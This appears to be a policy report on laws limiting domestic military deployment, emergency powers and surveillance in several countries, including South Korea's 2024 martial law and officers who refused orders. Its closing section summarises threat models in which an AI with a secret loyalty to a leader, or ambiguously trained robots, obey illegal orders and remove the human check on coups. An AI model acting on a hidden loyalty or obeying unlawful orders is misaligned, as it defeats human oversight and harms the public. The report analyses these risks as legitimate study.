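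France is unusual in regulating by statute how requisitioned soldiers may use cameras. Since 2022, prefects have been able to authorise police, gendarmes and soldiers on missions such as Sentinelle to film from drones for listed purposes, including the security of gatherings likely to cause serious disorder. The drones may not record sound or use face recognition, and the authorities may not automatically match the pictures with other personal data. An administrative court can suspend an authorisation within days. These limits address the march in the American example more directly than anything in the Posse Comitatus Act. However, they apply only to pictures taken from aircraft, so an analyst's use of phone records would fall under other laws.

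Gendarmes have broader access to data. They keep a database of people who may threaten public security, and a 2020 decree allowed it to include political opinions and trade union membership. France's highest administrative court refused to suspend the decree in January 2021, partly because the decree did not allow officers to add people merely for belonging to a union. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics also let police and gendarmes test AI that scans video for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, again without face recognition. The forces most likely to use AI on a crowd in France are partly military, and the most important rules are those they share with the police.

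### Canada's pandemic monitoring

Canada can deploy troops at home without invoking the Emergencies Act, and its provinces have a large part in that decision. Under the National Defence Act, a province's attorney general can demand troops in writing when a riot or disturbance is, or is likely to be, beyond the powers of the civil authorities. The head of the armed forces must call out troops but decides how many to send. Within seven days, the attorney general must start an inquiry into the reasons for the call-out. The federal government can also authorise military help for the police, usually only if it is in the national interest and nothing else would work.

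When a Canadian province calls out soldiers, they have the powers of police constables, which is close to the opposite of the American rule. They still act as a military unit and obey their own officers. Quebec used this procedure in 1990 during an armed standoff at Oka, where Mohawk protesters were resisting the expansion of a golf course onto land they claimed.

In 2020 the forces monitored and tried to influence people without using any of these powers against them. While soldiers were helping in care homes during the COVID-19 pandemic, the command in charge of military operations drew up a plan to shape public opinion with methods similar to those used in Afghanistan. It justified the plan partly as a way to prevent civil disobedience. Separately, a military intelligence team in Ontario collected public social media posts, including material about Black Lives Matter organisers, and passed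 some of its reports to the provincial government. The forces said they needed the information to protect the troops and their mission.

General Jonathan Vance, then head of the armed forces, stopped the influence campaign and asked a retired major-general, Daniel Gosselin, to investigate. Gosselin reported in December 2020 that the command had not sought the government's approval because it thought it did not need any. Staff had treated the pandemic as an opportunity to monitor the public and practise techniques meant for operations abroad.

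The rules on requisition did not restrict the monitoring, because no province had asked for troops to deal with disorder and the soldiers involved had confronted nobody. Canada's Privacy Act applied, but it lets a department collect personal information that relates directly to its programmes or activities, and a commander can describe "awareness" of the public as part of almost any mission. Military intelligence also rested largely on the government's inherited executive powers. In 2018 and 2019, a committee of parliamentarians with access to secret information recommended that Parliament consider passing a law to govern this work, but Parliament had not passed one when the monitoring began.

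Gosselin's inquiry produced a frank account of what had gone wrong, and an internal order ended the campaign. But the inquiry began because the head of the armed forces wanted one, and the public learned the details largely through journalists. Independent bodies, including the privacy commissioner and an intelligence review agency created in 2019, can also examine the military.

### Mexico's move in the other direction

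Mexico's constitution once had a rule almost as strict as Germany's. In peacetime, military authorities could perform only functions with an "exact connection" to military discipline. Governments sent soldiers to fight drug cartels anyway, on a large scale from 2006.

In 2019 Mexico replaced its federal police with a National Guard that the constitution defined as civilian, though most of its members came from the army and navy. A 2022 law transferred control of the Guard to the defence ministry, but the Supreme Court struck down the main part of that transfer in April 2023. The governing party and its allies then won enough seats to amend the constitution, and in September 2024 they amended it to place the Guard under the defence ministry. The same amendment rewrote the old peacetime rule to let the military do whatever the constitution and ordinary laws provide for. A further amendment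 that October barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments, so they could not block this transfer as the Supreme Court had in 2023.

France and Mexico both have large police forces with military status, but France moved its gendarmes from the defence ministry to the interior ministry, while Mexico did the reverse. The Mexican government has serious reasons for its choice. Many local police forces are weak or corrupt, the cartels are heavily armed, and surveys show that the public trusts the military far more than the police.

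New laws in July 2025 gave this force more data. One created a central intelligence platform, involving the National Guard and other agencies, that connects government and private databases, including vehicle, phone, tax and biometric records. Another introduced a national identity number linked to fingerprints and iris scans, which the government defended as a way to find some of the more than 120,000 people reported missing. Officials need a judge's permission to intercept private communications, but digital rights groups objected that officials can consult the platform without it. Earlier in 2025, Congress had abolished the independent institute that supervised data protection and given most of its work to a government ministry.

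Mexico's experience gives good reason to doubt that internal rules will be enough. Forensic tests and documents hacked from the defence ministry indicated that the army had used Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over phones, against Raymundo Ramos, a human rights defender investigating killings by soldiers. The army had no legal power to intercept his communications. Mexican law now treats policing by the military as normal, and the main remaining restrictions on analysis concern how officials obtain certain data rather than what they may infer from it.

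| Country | Who can send troops | What troops may do | Does the law cover observation and analysis? | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The defence ministry if one state asks; the cabinet in larger disasters | Give technical help; use military weapons only in extreme disasters or against dangerous drones | Yes, through privacy rights, but the ban on deployment leaves out technical help | Constitutional and administrative courts |
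| United Kingdom | A defence minister, usually at a civil authority's request | Guard, assist and use reasonable force, like other citizens | Partly, mainly covert surveillance of people | Ordinary courts and the surveillance tribunal |
| France | A civil authority, by written requisition | Guard and patrol; gendarmes have full police powers | Yes for drone pictures; other data fall under general laws | Administrative courts and the data protection authority |
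| Canada | A province, by written demand, or the federal government | Act as constables when a province calls them out | Partly, through broad privacy rules | Courts, the privacy commissioner and the intelligence review agency |
| Mexico | The president | Police the public through the National Guard | Partly, with a judge's order for interception but wide access to databases | Courts, but not for constitutional amendments |

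## What changes when a government declares an emergency?

An emergency can loosen the limits on both troops and data, but how far depends on what the government has declared. When soldiers only help the police, as British troops did after the Manchester Arena bombing, nobody gains new powers and the usual law applies. When the government formally declares a state of emergency, it gains extra powers already set out in a statute or constitution, such as banning gatherings or freezing bank accounts. Civilians still run the country, and the government might not use soldiers at all. Under martial law, the military takes over some of the work of civilian government and, in the strongest form, tries civilians in its own courts. Under the US Insurrection Act, troops enforce the law alongside civilian authorities rather than replacing them, so invoking it is not martial law.

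Some governments use exceptional powers without formally declaring an emergency. The International Law Association (2020) calls these situations de facto emergencies. They are harder to challenge because there is no declaration with an end date or a list of powers for a court to examine.

### Rights that survive an emergency

Most countries, including the United States, have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 4 of this treaty lets a government temporarily suspend, or "derogate" from, some of its obligations. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of experts that monitors the treaty, explains the conditions in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). The emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the government must officially proclaim it. The government must also immediately tell the other member countries which rights it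 is suspending and why. Some governments have skipped this step, and the committee learned of their emergencies only by chance.

A government can never suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It also cannot suspend the right to recognition as a person before the law, or the bans on jailing people over a broken contract and on punishing acts that were legal at the time. The committee adds that courts must remain able to rule without delay on whether a detention is lawful.

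A government may suspend privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, the rights most at stake when an army analyses a crowd, because they are not on the list of rights that can never be suspended. Besides proving that the emergency is real, it must show that the situation strictly requires each measure, including how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers. In the hypothetical American march, a riot in one district would not justify a year of phone tracking across the metropolitan area.

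The committee doubts that protests would often meet this test. Even when a mass demonstration includes some violence, it thinks the ordinary limits on assembly are generally enough. Article 21 already lets governments restrict gatherings when necessary for reasons such as public safety.

These rules have much less force in American courts than their wording suggests. The committee's comments are influential but not binding. When the United States ratified the treaty in 1992, the Senate declared that the treaty's main articles were not self-executing, so people cannot sue on the treaty alone.

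### Soldiers and force at a protest

According to *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*, a protest loses protection under Article 21 only if serious violence is widespread. Pushing, shoving and blocking traffic do not count as violence. If a few participants commit isolated attacks, the others keep their protection, so a march of 100,000 people with 50 violent participants would still be a peaceful assembly.

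The committee also says governments should not use the military to police assemblies. If they do so in exceptional circumstances, the soldiers need human rights training and must follow the same rules as the police.

The main rules on force are in the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). Officers must try non-violent means first. They may fire at people only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few similarly grave situations, and only when less extreme means would fail. A software score suggesting that a marcher might become violent is not an imminent threat. Neither political instability nor any other public emergency justifies an exception to these rules, so declaring an emergency does not change when a soldier may shoot.

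The *Basic Principles* are not a treaty, and they cover soldiers who exercise police powers, especially arrest or detention. A military analyst who only runs a model could therefore not be covered. The UN Human Rights Committee partly addresses this gap for weapons. It says that at protests, governments are fully responsible for any remotely controlled weapons and must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention.

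### Face recognition and automated lists

The leading judgment on face recognition at protests came from the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro several days later. A Russian court fined him for holding a one-man demonstration without giving notice.

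Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, partly because nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly and the government would not say how they had done it. The US Supreme Court was far less generous to the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, who lost because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

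The judges ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's privacy and freedom of expression. They said that face recognition required a high level of justification, and that live face recognition required the highest, but his offence was minor and harmed nobody. Russian law allowed the police to use the technology for any offence and set no clear limits on whom they could target. The data also needed extra protection because it revealed his political opinions.

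The European Court of Human Rights did not ban facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia*. Cocito (2024) reads the judgment as requiring detailed rules and safeguards before police use the technology to identify protesters. A government with such rules could still argue for using it against a violent riot. The case did not involve a declared emergency, so the court did not decide how much further a government could go after suspending the right to privacy. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights by the time of the judgment, so the ruling was more useful as guidance for other European countries than as a remedy for Russians.

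No comparable international ruling deals with software that ranks protesters, but existing standards cover much of what happens after the ranking. The European Court of Human Rights said that safeguards matter more when police process personal data automatically, and called for rules on storage, access and destruction. The UN Human Rights Committee says police may not stop and search people merely because officers associate them with a peaceful protest. Detaining someone to keep them away from a protest requires proof that the person intends to commit or incite violence there. The hypothetical list of 1,050 marchers, on which only one name in 20 was correct, would fall far short of that proof.

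### Emergency powers in the United States

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs most federal emergency declarations but does not define an emergency. The president issues a proclamation and names the statutes he intends to use. The Brennan Center has counted more than 130 powers that a declaration can make available. In January 2025 President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border, which let him call up reservists and redirect military construction money. The declaration did not allow troops to make arrests, because the Posse Comitatus Act has no general exception for declared emergencies.

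Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president the most far-reaching power over communications. In a national emergency, the president may close or take control of radio stations and devices that emit radio waves. Congress was thinking of broadcasters, but phones and wireless routers emit radio waves too. The power over wired networks applies only during a war or the threat of one. No president has tried to use section 706 to shut down the internet, and any who did would face a First Amendment challenge.

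Another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president freeze property and demand records of transactions in response to a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government has also used it against Americans. In 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, a Muslim charity in Ohio, while it investigated alleged links to Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment and that the government should have obtained a warrant.

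Congress has little control over how long an emergency lasts. Under the original National Emergencies Act, the two houses could end one by a vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's first border emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. In 2023, it ended the COVID-19 emergency with a resolution that President Biden signed.

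Emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, which takes little more than a notice. Presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

### Martial law and open courts

No federal statute lets the president declare martial law, and the Supreme Court has twice restricted what the military can do under it. In 1864 the Army arrested Lambdin Milligan, a civilian in Indiana, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring to help the Confederacy. The court ruled in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that the commission had no authority to try him, because Indiana was not a battlefield and its courts were working. Five justices held that martial law "can never exist where the courts are open". The other four agreed that Milligan should go free but thought Congress could have authorised such trials.

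Hawaii's governor declared martial law hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The Army closed the civilian courts, censored the mail, and fingerprinted most of the population. Military courts convicted Lloyd Duncan, a shipyard worker, of assaulting two Marine guards, and Harry White, a stockbroker, of embezzlement. In *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946), the Supreme Court ruled that when Congress allowed martial law in Hawaii, it had not meant to let the Army replace civilian courts.

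Both decisions came after the fighting was over, and they protect civilians mainly from military trial. An army that used software to identify protesters but left the trials to ordinary judges would not break either decision's rule, though it could break others. Still, *Milligan* gives a president little room to justify martial law with a forecast, since the majority said that a threatened invasion was not enough and that the necessity had to be "actual and present".

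### Canada's frozen accounts

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) replaced the War Measures Act, which governments had used to detain people without trial. The new act defines four kinds of emergency, each with its own powers and time limit. A public order emergency lapses after 30 days unless the government extends it, and Parliament must vote on whether to confirm the declaration.

Canada's government first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022. For about three weeks, trucks had blocked the streets around Parliament in protest against COVID-19 restrictions and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Other protesters had blocked border crossings, although police cleared the one at Windsor the day before the declaration. The cabinet banned certain gatherings and ordered banks to stop serving anyone involved in them, but Trudeau did not send in soldiers.

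Police gave banks the names of people under criminal investigation and of others taking part in the protest, according to Canadian Underwriter's *No one's auto insurance was suspended under the Emergencies Act*. The banks then checked the names, which no judge had approved, against their customers. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, said in its *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) that its list covered "influencers" in the protest and vehicle owners or drivers who would not leave, but not donors. A finance official told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the banks had frozen about 280 accounts, cards and credit lines, worth around C$8 million.

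The government revoked the emergency on 23 February, which automatically ended the orders. The act also required it to set up an inquiry within 60 days. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal standard, but wrote that he did not consider the factual basis "overwhelming" (CPAC, *The Commission's Report*, 2023). He blamed police failures and disputes between governments for making the act necessary, and thought freezing accounts had been effective. But the order gave people no procedure for getting off the list, although one might have encouraged them to go home (*Report calls out policing failures, Ontario's inaction during 'unsafe and chaotic' protest*, 2023).

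The courts disagreed with him. In January 2024 Richard Mosley, a Federal Court judge, ruled that there had been no national emergency, although he admitted he might have made the same decision as the cabinet at the time. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. In *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the court explained that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that existing laws were inadequate. The protest ban violated freedom of expression because it criminalized even people who were not breaching the peace. The bank order violated the right against unreasonable searches because it made banks disclose customers' property without a warrant, based only on a "reason to believe".

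The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (CP24, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). Ministers did have to act on incomplete information, but the Emergencies Act requires reasonable grounds. If courts could never examine those grounds, the cabinet alone would decide whether it had met the requirement.

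*Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026) observes that courts in countries with a similar legal tradition have usually deferred to governments on emergency declarations. The Canadian judges had an advantage over American ones because they could compare the facts with Parliament's definition of a national emergency. The U.S. National Emergencies Act contains no such definition.

### India's special powers

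India's Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act dates from 1958, when the government faced a separatist revolt in the north-east. Under the Act, soldiers in any area that officials declare "disturbed" may arrest and search people without a warrant. After a warning, they may also shoot to kill someone who breaks a ban on gatherings of five or more people, if they think it necessary for public order. This power to kill is far broader than the UN principles allow.

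Nobody may prosecute or sue a soldier for using these powers without the central government's permission, which it almost never gives. The defence ministry told parliament in 2018 that it had refused 47 of 50 requests from Jammu and Kashmir since 2001, and that the other three were still pending. The army argues that without this protection, soldiers fighting insurgents would face endless malicious lawsuits.

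In December 2021 soldiers in Nagaland, acting on intelligence about militants, ambushed a truck and killed six coal miners on their way home. More civilians died in the clashes that followed. State police charged 30 soldiers, but the central government refused permission to prosecute them. The requirement for this permission could also protect soldiers who acted on a mistaken recommendation from a decision support system, since it applies whatever the source of the mistake.

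India's Supreme Court upheld the act in 1997 but said that officials must review each declaration every six months. Officials often extended the declarations anyway. Also in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee criticised India for in effect using emergency powers without notifying other countries. The Supreme Court later considered a petition alleging 1,528 unlawful killings in Manipur between 1979 and 2012. A commission it appointed examined six cases and found that none was a genuine gunfight. In 2016 the court warned that keeping troops in place indefinitely would make a mockery of democracy.

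The government has withdrawn the act from Tripura, Meghalaya and much of Assam, so temporary powers can end even after decades. But it restored the act in parts of Manipur after ethnic violence broke out there in 2023.

### Which limits shorten an emergency?

| | Time limit | Vote to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2022 | 30 days | Parliament must confirm | Ended after nine days |
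| France, 2015 | 12 days | Parliament must extend | Lasted nearly two years |
| United States, 1979 (Iran) | One year | None; the president renews | Renewed for more than 40 years |
| India, 1958 act | Six-month reviews since 1997 | None; officials renew | Still in force in some areas |

Time limits do little if the official who benefits from the powers can renew them alone. Requiring a vote of the legislature is better because the emergency ends if the government cannot win a majority. South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law within hours of its declaration in December 2024. But legislators rarely want to look weak during a crisis. France's parliament extended the emergency that followed the 2015 Paris attacks six times. In 2017 it passed a law that kept milder versions of several emergency powers, initially until the end of 2020, and in 2021 it made them permanent.

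Clearing trucks is easier than defeating terrorists or insurgents, so Canada's shorter emergency does not prove that its act worked better. The strongest argument for the act's design is that it forced the government to explain itself afterwards. The inquiry and the courts came too late to prevent people from losing access to their money for days, but the next cabinet will know that judges may check its reasons. India's rule on prosecutions, by contrast, lets the government block one of the main forms of later review.

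### What happens to emergency surveillance

Governments sometimes dismantle surveillance systems after an emergency, but often slowly or only in part. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme by leaking documents in 2013. A federal oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, though it could have lasted much longer without the leak. The agency later shut down the narrower system that replaced it.

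Some governments limited pandemic surveillance better than others. Singapore said that data from its contact-tracing app would be used only to trace infections, then admitted in January 2021 that police could obtain it. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to investigations of serious crimes. The government closed the system in 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records in one murder case. Israel let its internal security service track infected people's phones using a database built to fight terrorism, which remained after the health programme ended.

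In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used pandemic software against protesters by switching the health codes of more than 1,300 people to red, which restricted their movement. Many were bank customers who had planned to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. The city punished five officials, and China dropped most of its health-code checks that December.

These are prominent cases rather than a representative sample, but they suggest that governments find it easier to close a system with a single purpose, such as a contact-tracing app, than one that intelligence agencies already use for other work. AI makes this harder because deleting the original records does not delete the lists that software made from them or the models trained on them. A law that ends an emergency programme would have to cover those lists and models too.

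## Who can refuse an unlawful order when AI does the work?

South Korea's parliament ended martial law within hours in December 2024, partly because some of the soldiers sent to stop the vote made little effort to do so. Courts usually act after troops have carried out an order, but the people who receive it can act beforehand. American law requires troops to refuse some orders, though this duty is narrower than it sounds.

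### A narrow duty

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members, makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer can bring a dishonourable discharge and five years in prison, or death in wartime. Military courts presume that an order is lawful, and soldiers who disobey it do so at their own risk. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

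*Brief for Amici Curiae Representative Maggie Goodlander* (Goodlander, Crow and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the Department of Defense's manual, troops "must refuse to comply with clearly illegal orders". But the manual also tells soldiers that they need not check every order for doubtful legal points. Under the best-known test, obeying orders is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was unlawful. The test comes from the case of William Calley, an Army lieutenant who killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968 and said he had been following orders. A military appeals court upheld his murder conviction in 1973.

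These rules favour obedience when a soldier is unsure. Soldiers who obey an order that turns out to be unlawful have a defence unless the illegality was obvious, but an honest mistake generally does not excuse those who refuse an order that turns out to be lawful. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia because he thought the deployment was illegal. The military judge ruled that the order was lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

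Breaches of the Posse Comitatus Act are usually harder to recognize than murder. Federal judges have used three different tests to identify them, and superiors told soldiers in Los Angeles that crowd control was lawful. An order to search a database for marchers would look even more ordinary than an order to control a crowd. An analyst who refused it would risk prison over a legal question on which the Office of Legal Counsel and the Ninth Circuit may disagree.

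### The video about illegal orders

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, who had all served in the military or the Central Intelligence Agency, posted a video called "Don't Give Up the Ship". They told troops that threats to the Constitution were also coming "from right here at home", and that "you must refuse illegal orders". Two days later President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" In February 2026 the Justice Department reportedly asked a grand jury to indict all six, and the grand jury refused. This account comes from a court brief by five of the six, Goodlander and colleagues.

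The sixth, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, is a retired Navy captain, so the Pentagon could threaten his rank and pension. Defense Secretary Hegseth censured him in January, writing that the video was "clearly intended to undermine good order and military discipline", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Moves to Censure Kelly Over ‘Unlawful Orders’ Video* (2026). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) reports that the letter also cited Kelly's criticism of the National Guard deployments in American cities.

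Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the Pentagon from disciplining him. The government appealed, arguing that the video had encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

Lucas (2026), in *Judge Weighs in on War Department Censure of Sen. Mark Kelly*, reasonably criticizes the lawmakers for never clearly defining an illegal order in their video. They described the law accurately, but a soldier who took the video as encouragement to refuse doubtful orders could be court-martialed. It is much harder to read what they said as advice to disobey lawful orders.

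Leon's ruling does little to help the people who would receive such orders. He said Hegseth might have had an argument for punishing an active-duty officer (Washington Times, 2026). A senator who has retired from the military can therefore remind troops of their duty to refuse unlawful orders more safely than a serving colonel can.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m., calling the liberals who controlled the National Assembly "anti-state" forces. A decree from the army chief took effect at 11 p.m. It banned protests, strikes, and political activity, including the Assembly's work. It placed the media under military control, ordered striking trainee doctors back to work, and let soldiers arrest and search people without a warrant.

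South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency. The president must lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it, and nothing in the constitution lets him suspend the Assembly. Yoon's opponents therefore needed 151 of the 300 members to get into the chamber and vote to lift martial law.

Prosecutors later said that about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police took part that night, at the Assembly and elsewhere. Police closed the Assembly's gates, and special forces flew in by helicopter. Some officers obstructed the operation:

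- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who handled flight clearances over central Seoul, repeatedly refused to let the helicopters in because nobody would explain their mission. He delayed them by about 40 minutes.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander ordered him to pull lawmakers out of the building. He told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly.
- Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, received a similar order and did not pass it on to his men.
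- Military lawyers at the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected to a plan to seize the election commission's servers, and teams sent to do it waited nearby instead.
- Hong Jang-won, a senior intelligence official, said the command's head asked him to help locate politicians on an arrest list. He did not do it.

The head of the special forces, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the door and drag people out. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers. Other soldiers followed their orders, breaking windows to enter the building and cutting the power to part of it shortly after the vote.

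Just after 1 a.m., all 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in at about 4:30 a.m., and his cabinet lifted the decree.

### Did the soldiers stop it?

Only parliament could lawfully end martial law. If every soldier had gone home but the lawmakers had not voted, the decree would have remained in force, and Yoon could have looked for other troops.

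Members of the public helped the lawmakers to vote. Thousands gathered outside, where some stood in front of military vehicles and others helped lawmakers climb the fence. Inside, parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers.

The officers who stalled gave the members time to assemble. The helicopters landed shortly before midnight, and about an hour later enough members had reached the chamber for a majority. Without Colonel Kim's delay, the first special forces would have had well over an hour and a half to take control of an almost empty building. It is impossible to know whether they would have succeeded. Soldiers willing to shoot could probably have got past the furniture and the crowd at any point.

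The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It said the National Assembly had been able to vote quickly to lift martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that the commanders' refusals "probably prevented a greater catastrophe". That is plausible, but it leaves out the lawmakers who climbed the fence to reach the vote and the people who helped them.

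Most of these officers stalled instead of openly refusing, which made it harder for their superiors to replace them. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian openly refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison for five years, and other officers led his army into the city.

### The trials so far

A district court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and his appeal is pending. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for crimes that included falsifying the official proclamation and using his security forces to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). On 26 November the court confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge, his first final acquittal (The Korea Times, 2026, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*).

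An appeals court had sentenced Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, to 15 years. On 19 November the Supreme Court voted nine to three to overturn his conviction for aiding Yoon and sent the case back. According to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, prosecutors had not proved that Han intended to help Yoon when he called ministers to a cabinet meeting. The court left other findings against him in place, including that he discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media.

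Prosecutors also charged senior commanders, including Kwak, who had cooperated with investigators. If it is this hard to prove what a prime minister intended, convicting an analyst who ran a search without knowing its purpose would be even harder.

### How American troops have behaved since 2025

The evidence on American troops is thinner. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported low morale in the Los Angeles deployment. At least 105 Guard members had sought counselling, and two commanders who objected to the mission had been moved to other work. Of 72 soldiers whose enlistments were about to end, 55 said they would not renew. Deployments often make people unhappy for reasons such as time away from jobs and families, so these numbers do not measure how many thought the mission was wrong.

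In Illinois, two Guard members who were running for office said publicly that they would refuse to deploy against Chicago residents. The courts blocked that deployment before their pledge could be tested. Angeloni and Tremitiere (2026) warn in *A Year Later* that using troops for policing at home leads to escalation and disillusionment.

The troops have mostly done what their superiors asked. In June 2025, Marines in Los Angeles briefly detained an Army veteran who had stepped past yellow tape on his way to a government office. He was reportedly the first civilian they detained there. Low morale could make refusals less likely over time, because soldiers with doubts can leave when their contracts end, while those who approve of the mission stay.

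### Lawyers and inspectors who can say no

Few soldiers can judge a difficult legal question alone, so they depend on military lawyers. Each of the main services has a judge advocate general, its most senior lawyer. A statute bars anyone in the Department of Defense from interfering with that officer's independent legal advice.

The statute does not stop the president from replacing the lawyers. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought new candidates for all three posts, including the Navy's. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". Later that year the administration approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, which left fewer to advise commanders.

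A lawyer who has just seen two superiors dismissed has an obvious reason to be careful about objecting, even though presidents are entitled to choose senior advisers. There is no evidence that the new lawyers have approved orders the old ones would have rejected. Even when military lawyers do object, they can only advise commanders, not veto their decisions. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at Southern Command had warned that strikes on alleged drug boats could amount to unlawful killings, and that more senior officials overruled him.

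Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside government departments. In his first week back in office, Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the firings were unlawful. She did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give notice and fire them again. That month Hegseth announced changes to the military's complaints system, including an end to anonymous complaints. He said people had used complaints as a weapon against good commanders. That does happen, but a junior soldier who reports a general has good reason to want anonymity.

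An inspector general wrote the careful 2020 report on surveillance flights over protests. Similar work on AI would require someone who had access to classified systems and could safely displease the defence secretary.

### Why replacing people could remove the check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the best-known argument about AI and refusal in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and technicians, and must persuade or frighten them into helping. If AI systems could do all that work and obeyed only the leader, they argue, the leader would no longer need those people's help.

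The paper does not assume that militaries would openly buy software loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, a country in a tense international situation buys robots to replace soldiers. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. In another scenario, someone at an AI company builds a secret loyalty into a model, and the military fails to find it. Forethought thinks company executives are the people most likely to do this.

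The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. It describes governments replacing people with machines because the machines are cheaper or faster, and each replacement may be sensible by itself. As governments need fewer citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they have less reason to listen to the public, and this check on their power can disappear without anyone giving an illegal order.

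Both arguments may overrate human refusal as a safeguard, since it did not prevent the American detentions of 1942 or the shootings in Derry. People also refuse for bad reasons, including dislike of an elected government. Even so, a leader who does not know which officers will stall has to consider that some might before giving the order.

### How much replacement would it take?

Forethought writes about AI far more capable than any system available when the paper appeared, including robots that can do everything a soldier does. No army has such systems yet, although models have improved quickly since. The paper also argues that a leader would not have to automate the entire military, because a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

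Decision-support software could not have replaced the soldiers Yoon needed in Seoul to drag 190 lawmakers out of the chamber, and it would not have changed the minds of officers who thought the order was wrong. A full coup against a resisting parliament still requires people, or robots that do not yet exist.

Other refusals that night involved little physical work. Colonel Kim controlled access to airspace. An automated clearance system that checked only whether a request came from an authorised unit might have approved the helicopters immediately. The counterintelligence command asked Hong to help find politicians. With enough phone data and a good model, its own staff might have located them without involving another agency, and one fewer person could have refused and later testified.

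A leader would gain most by automating the few posts where one person can hold up everyone else. Many of these are desk jobs that involve checking a list or approving a request. Current AI is closer to being able to do this work than to policing a street, so the automation of these posts deserves attention sooner.

AI decision support can also weaken refusal even when it replaces no soldiers. The duty to disobey covers clearly illegal orders, and soldiers can recognise those only if they know what they are being asked to help with. In the hypothetical American march, a platoon receives a normal order to go to a street corner because the map shows a higher risk there. An analyst is asked to update a dataset, and a police officer sees a name on a phone. Someone who saw all three steps might object, but nobody below the commander has to be shown them.

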